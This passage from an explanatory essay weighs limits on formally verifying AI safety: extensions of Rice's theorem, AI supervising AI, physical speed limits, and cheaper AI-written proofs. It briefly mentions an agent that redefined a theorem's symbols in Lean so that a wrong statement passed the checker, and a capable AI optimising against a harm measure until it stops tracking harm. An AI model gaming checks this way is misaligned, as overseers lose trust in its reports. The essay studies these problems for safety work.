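Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends Rice's theorem in several ways and concludes that no algorithm can certify that a truly general AI will stay safe. One extension, to finite machines, uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement holds in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations, but accepts that an exhaustive search can settle the question for one fixed, finite system, though the search may take impossibly long. A single proof can also sometimes cover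 infinitely many systems. For example, the ground robot's theorem holds for every braking rate and reaction time that meets its conditions.

Another of the paper's theorems concerns programs that rewrite themselves by a fixed rule. If the rule would make at least one safe program unsafe, and some further technical conditions hold, no algorithm can decide for every program whether a rewrite will leave its safety status unchanged. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting safety can be certified only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

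That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. Suppose a robot keeps rewriting its route planner, but every version ends with the same line of code limiting the commanded speed to 2 m/s. Every version provably obeys the limit, even if the robot's behaviour never stops changing. The theorem does not apply to this robot because its rewriting never turns a program that obeys the limit into one that breaks it. Even when the theorem does apply, it rules out only a method that works for all programs. There may still be a simple safety proof for the sequence of versions that one particular system goes through.

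The paper also argues that using one AI to supervise another does not help, because a supervisor able to verify a general AI would have to be equally general and would need its own supervisor. This argument assumes that the supervisor must work out the AI's behaviour unaided, but a simple checker is enough if the AI has to supply a proof with each output.

Another theorem concerns verifiers that examine a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs and accept the system whenever all of that behaviour is correct. For any such verifier, there is a sequence of systems that behave correctly on those inputs and wrongly elsewhere. The theorem is a sound warning about relying on tests alone, but it does not cover verifiers that analyse the program itself. For example, the proof about the network with two neurons covered infinitely many inputs by considering two cases.

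Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, makes two other claims. The first, from work in progress, is that even simplified versions of the problem a system faces in checking the meaning of its own behaviour are *NP-complete*. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of such a problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Particular cases can still be easy. Verifying networks like those in the ACAS Xu prototype is also NP-complete, but Katz and colleagues proved several properties of those networks.

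Young's second claim is that any specification of an ambiguous outside concept such as "harm" must be incomplete. This is a more serious problem for the proposal, because even a perfect proof that a system meets an incomplete specification can permit harm that the specification leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge much of this difficulty, warning that a measure which normally tracks harm may stop doing so once a capable AI optimises against it. Narrower requirements, such as keeping a robot's speed below a limit, avoid the ambiguity but cover less.

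Young proposes enforcing limits physically, so that they hold whatever the software does. For example, a motor might be unable to drive a robot faster than 1.4 m/s. The braking robot would then stop in time on the wet floor even if its planner commanded a higher speed. It would not stop in time on ice, so whether a physical limit ensures safety also depends on assumptions about the environment.

### What cheaper proofs change

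For decades, the main practical objection to formal verification was the labour it required from experts, who had to write specifications and guide proofs by hand. Ammann notes that this effort grew quickly with the size of the system. Dalrymple and colleagues predicted in 2024 that AI would take over much of the work.

AI has since become much better at writing proofs. Ammann lists a 2025 paper in *Nature* on formal mathematical reasoning at olympiad level, and in autumn 2026 AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of major open problems. Systems with this ability should also be able to do much of the routine work of verifying software. The objection that verification is too expensive is therefore much weaker than it was in 2024, although proofs in mathematics do not show that AI can cheaply verify every large program.

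Faster verification is also becoming more necessary. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line software toolkit without human help, a job estimated to take engineers 2 to 17 weeks. People cannot carefully review code produced at that rate.

Easier proofs help indirectly with the world model. Engineers could use larger and more conservative models, because the extra cases would no longer make the proof impractical. They could verify a system again whenever a measurement changed, or calculate how slippery a floor can become before a guarantee fails. AI can also draft models and search for situations that the modellers overlooked.

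The objection that a model may not match the world remains. A correct proof settles a mathematical conjecture because the conjecture is an exact statement. But a proof that the braking robot stops on a floor that allows 4 m/s² of deceleration doesn't show that it will stop on a wet floor, which may allow less. An AI could produce many such proofs quickly, but someone would still have to measure how much deceleration the real floor allows.

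A proof checker also cannot detect that a correctly proved statement is the wrong one, as when the agent redefined a theorem's symbols in Lean. Ammann expects trust to depend on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. The programme is developing tools to help people audit them. Finding out what to model in the pharmaceutical supply chain began with interviewing the people who work in it.
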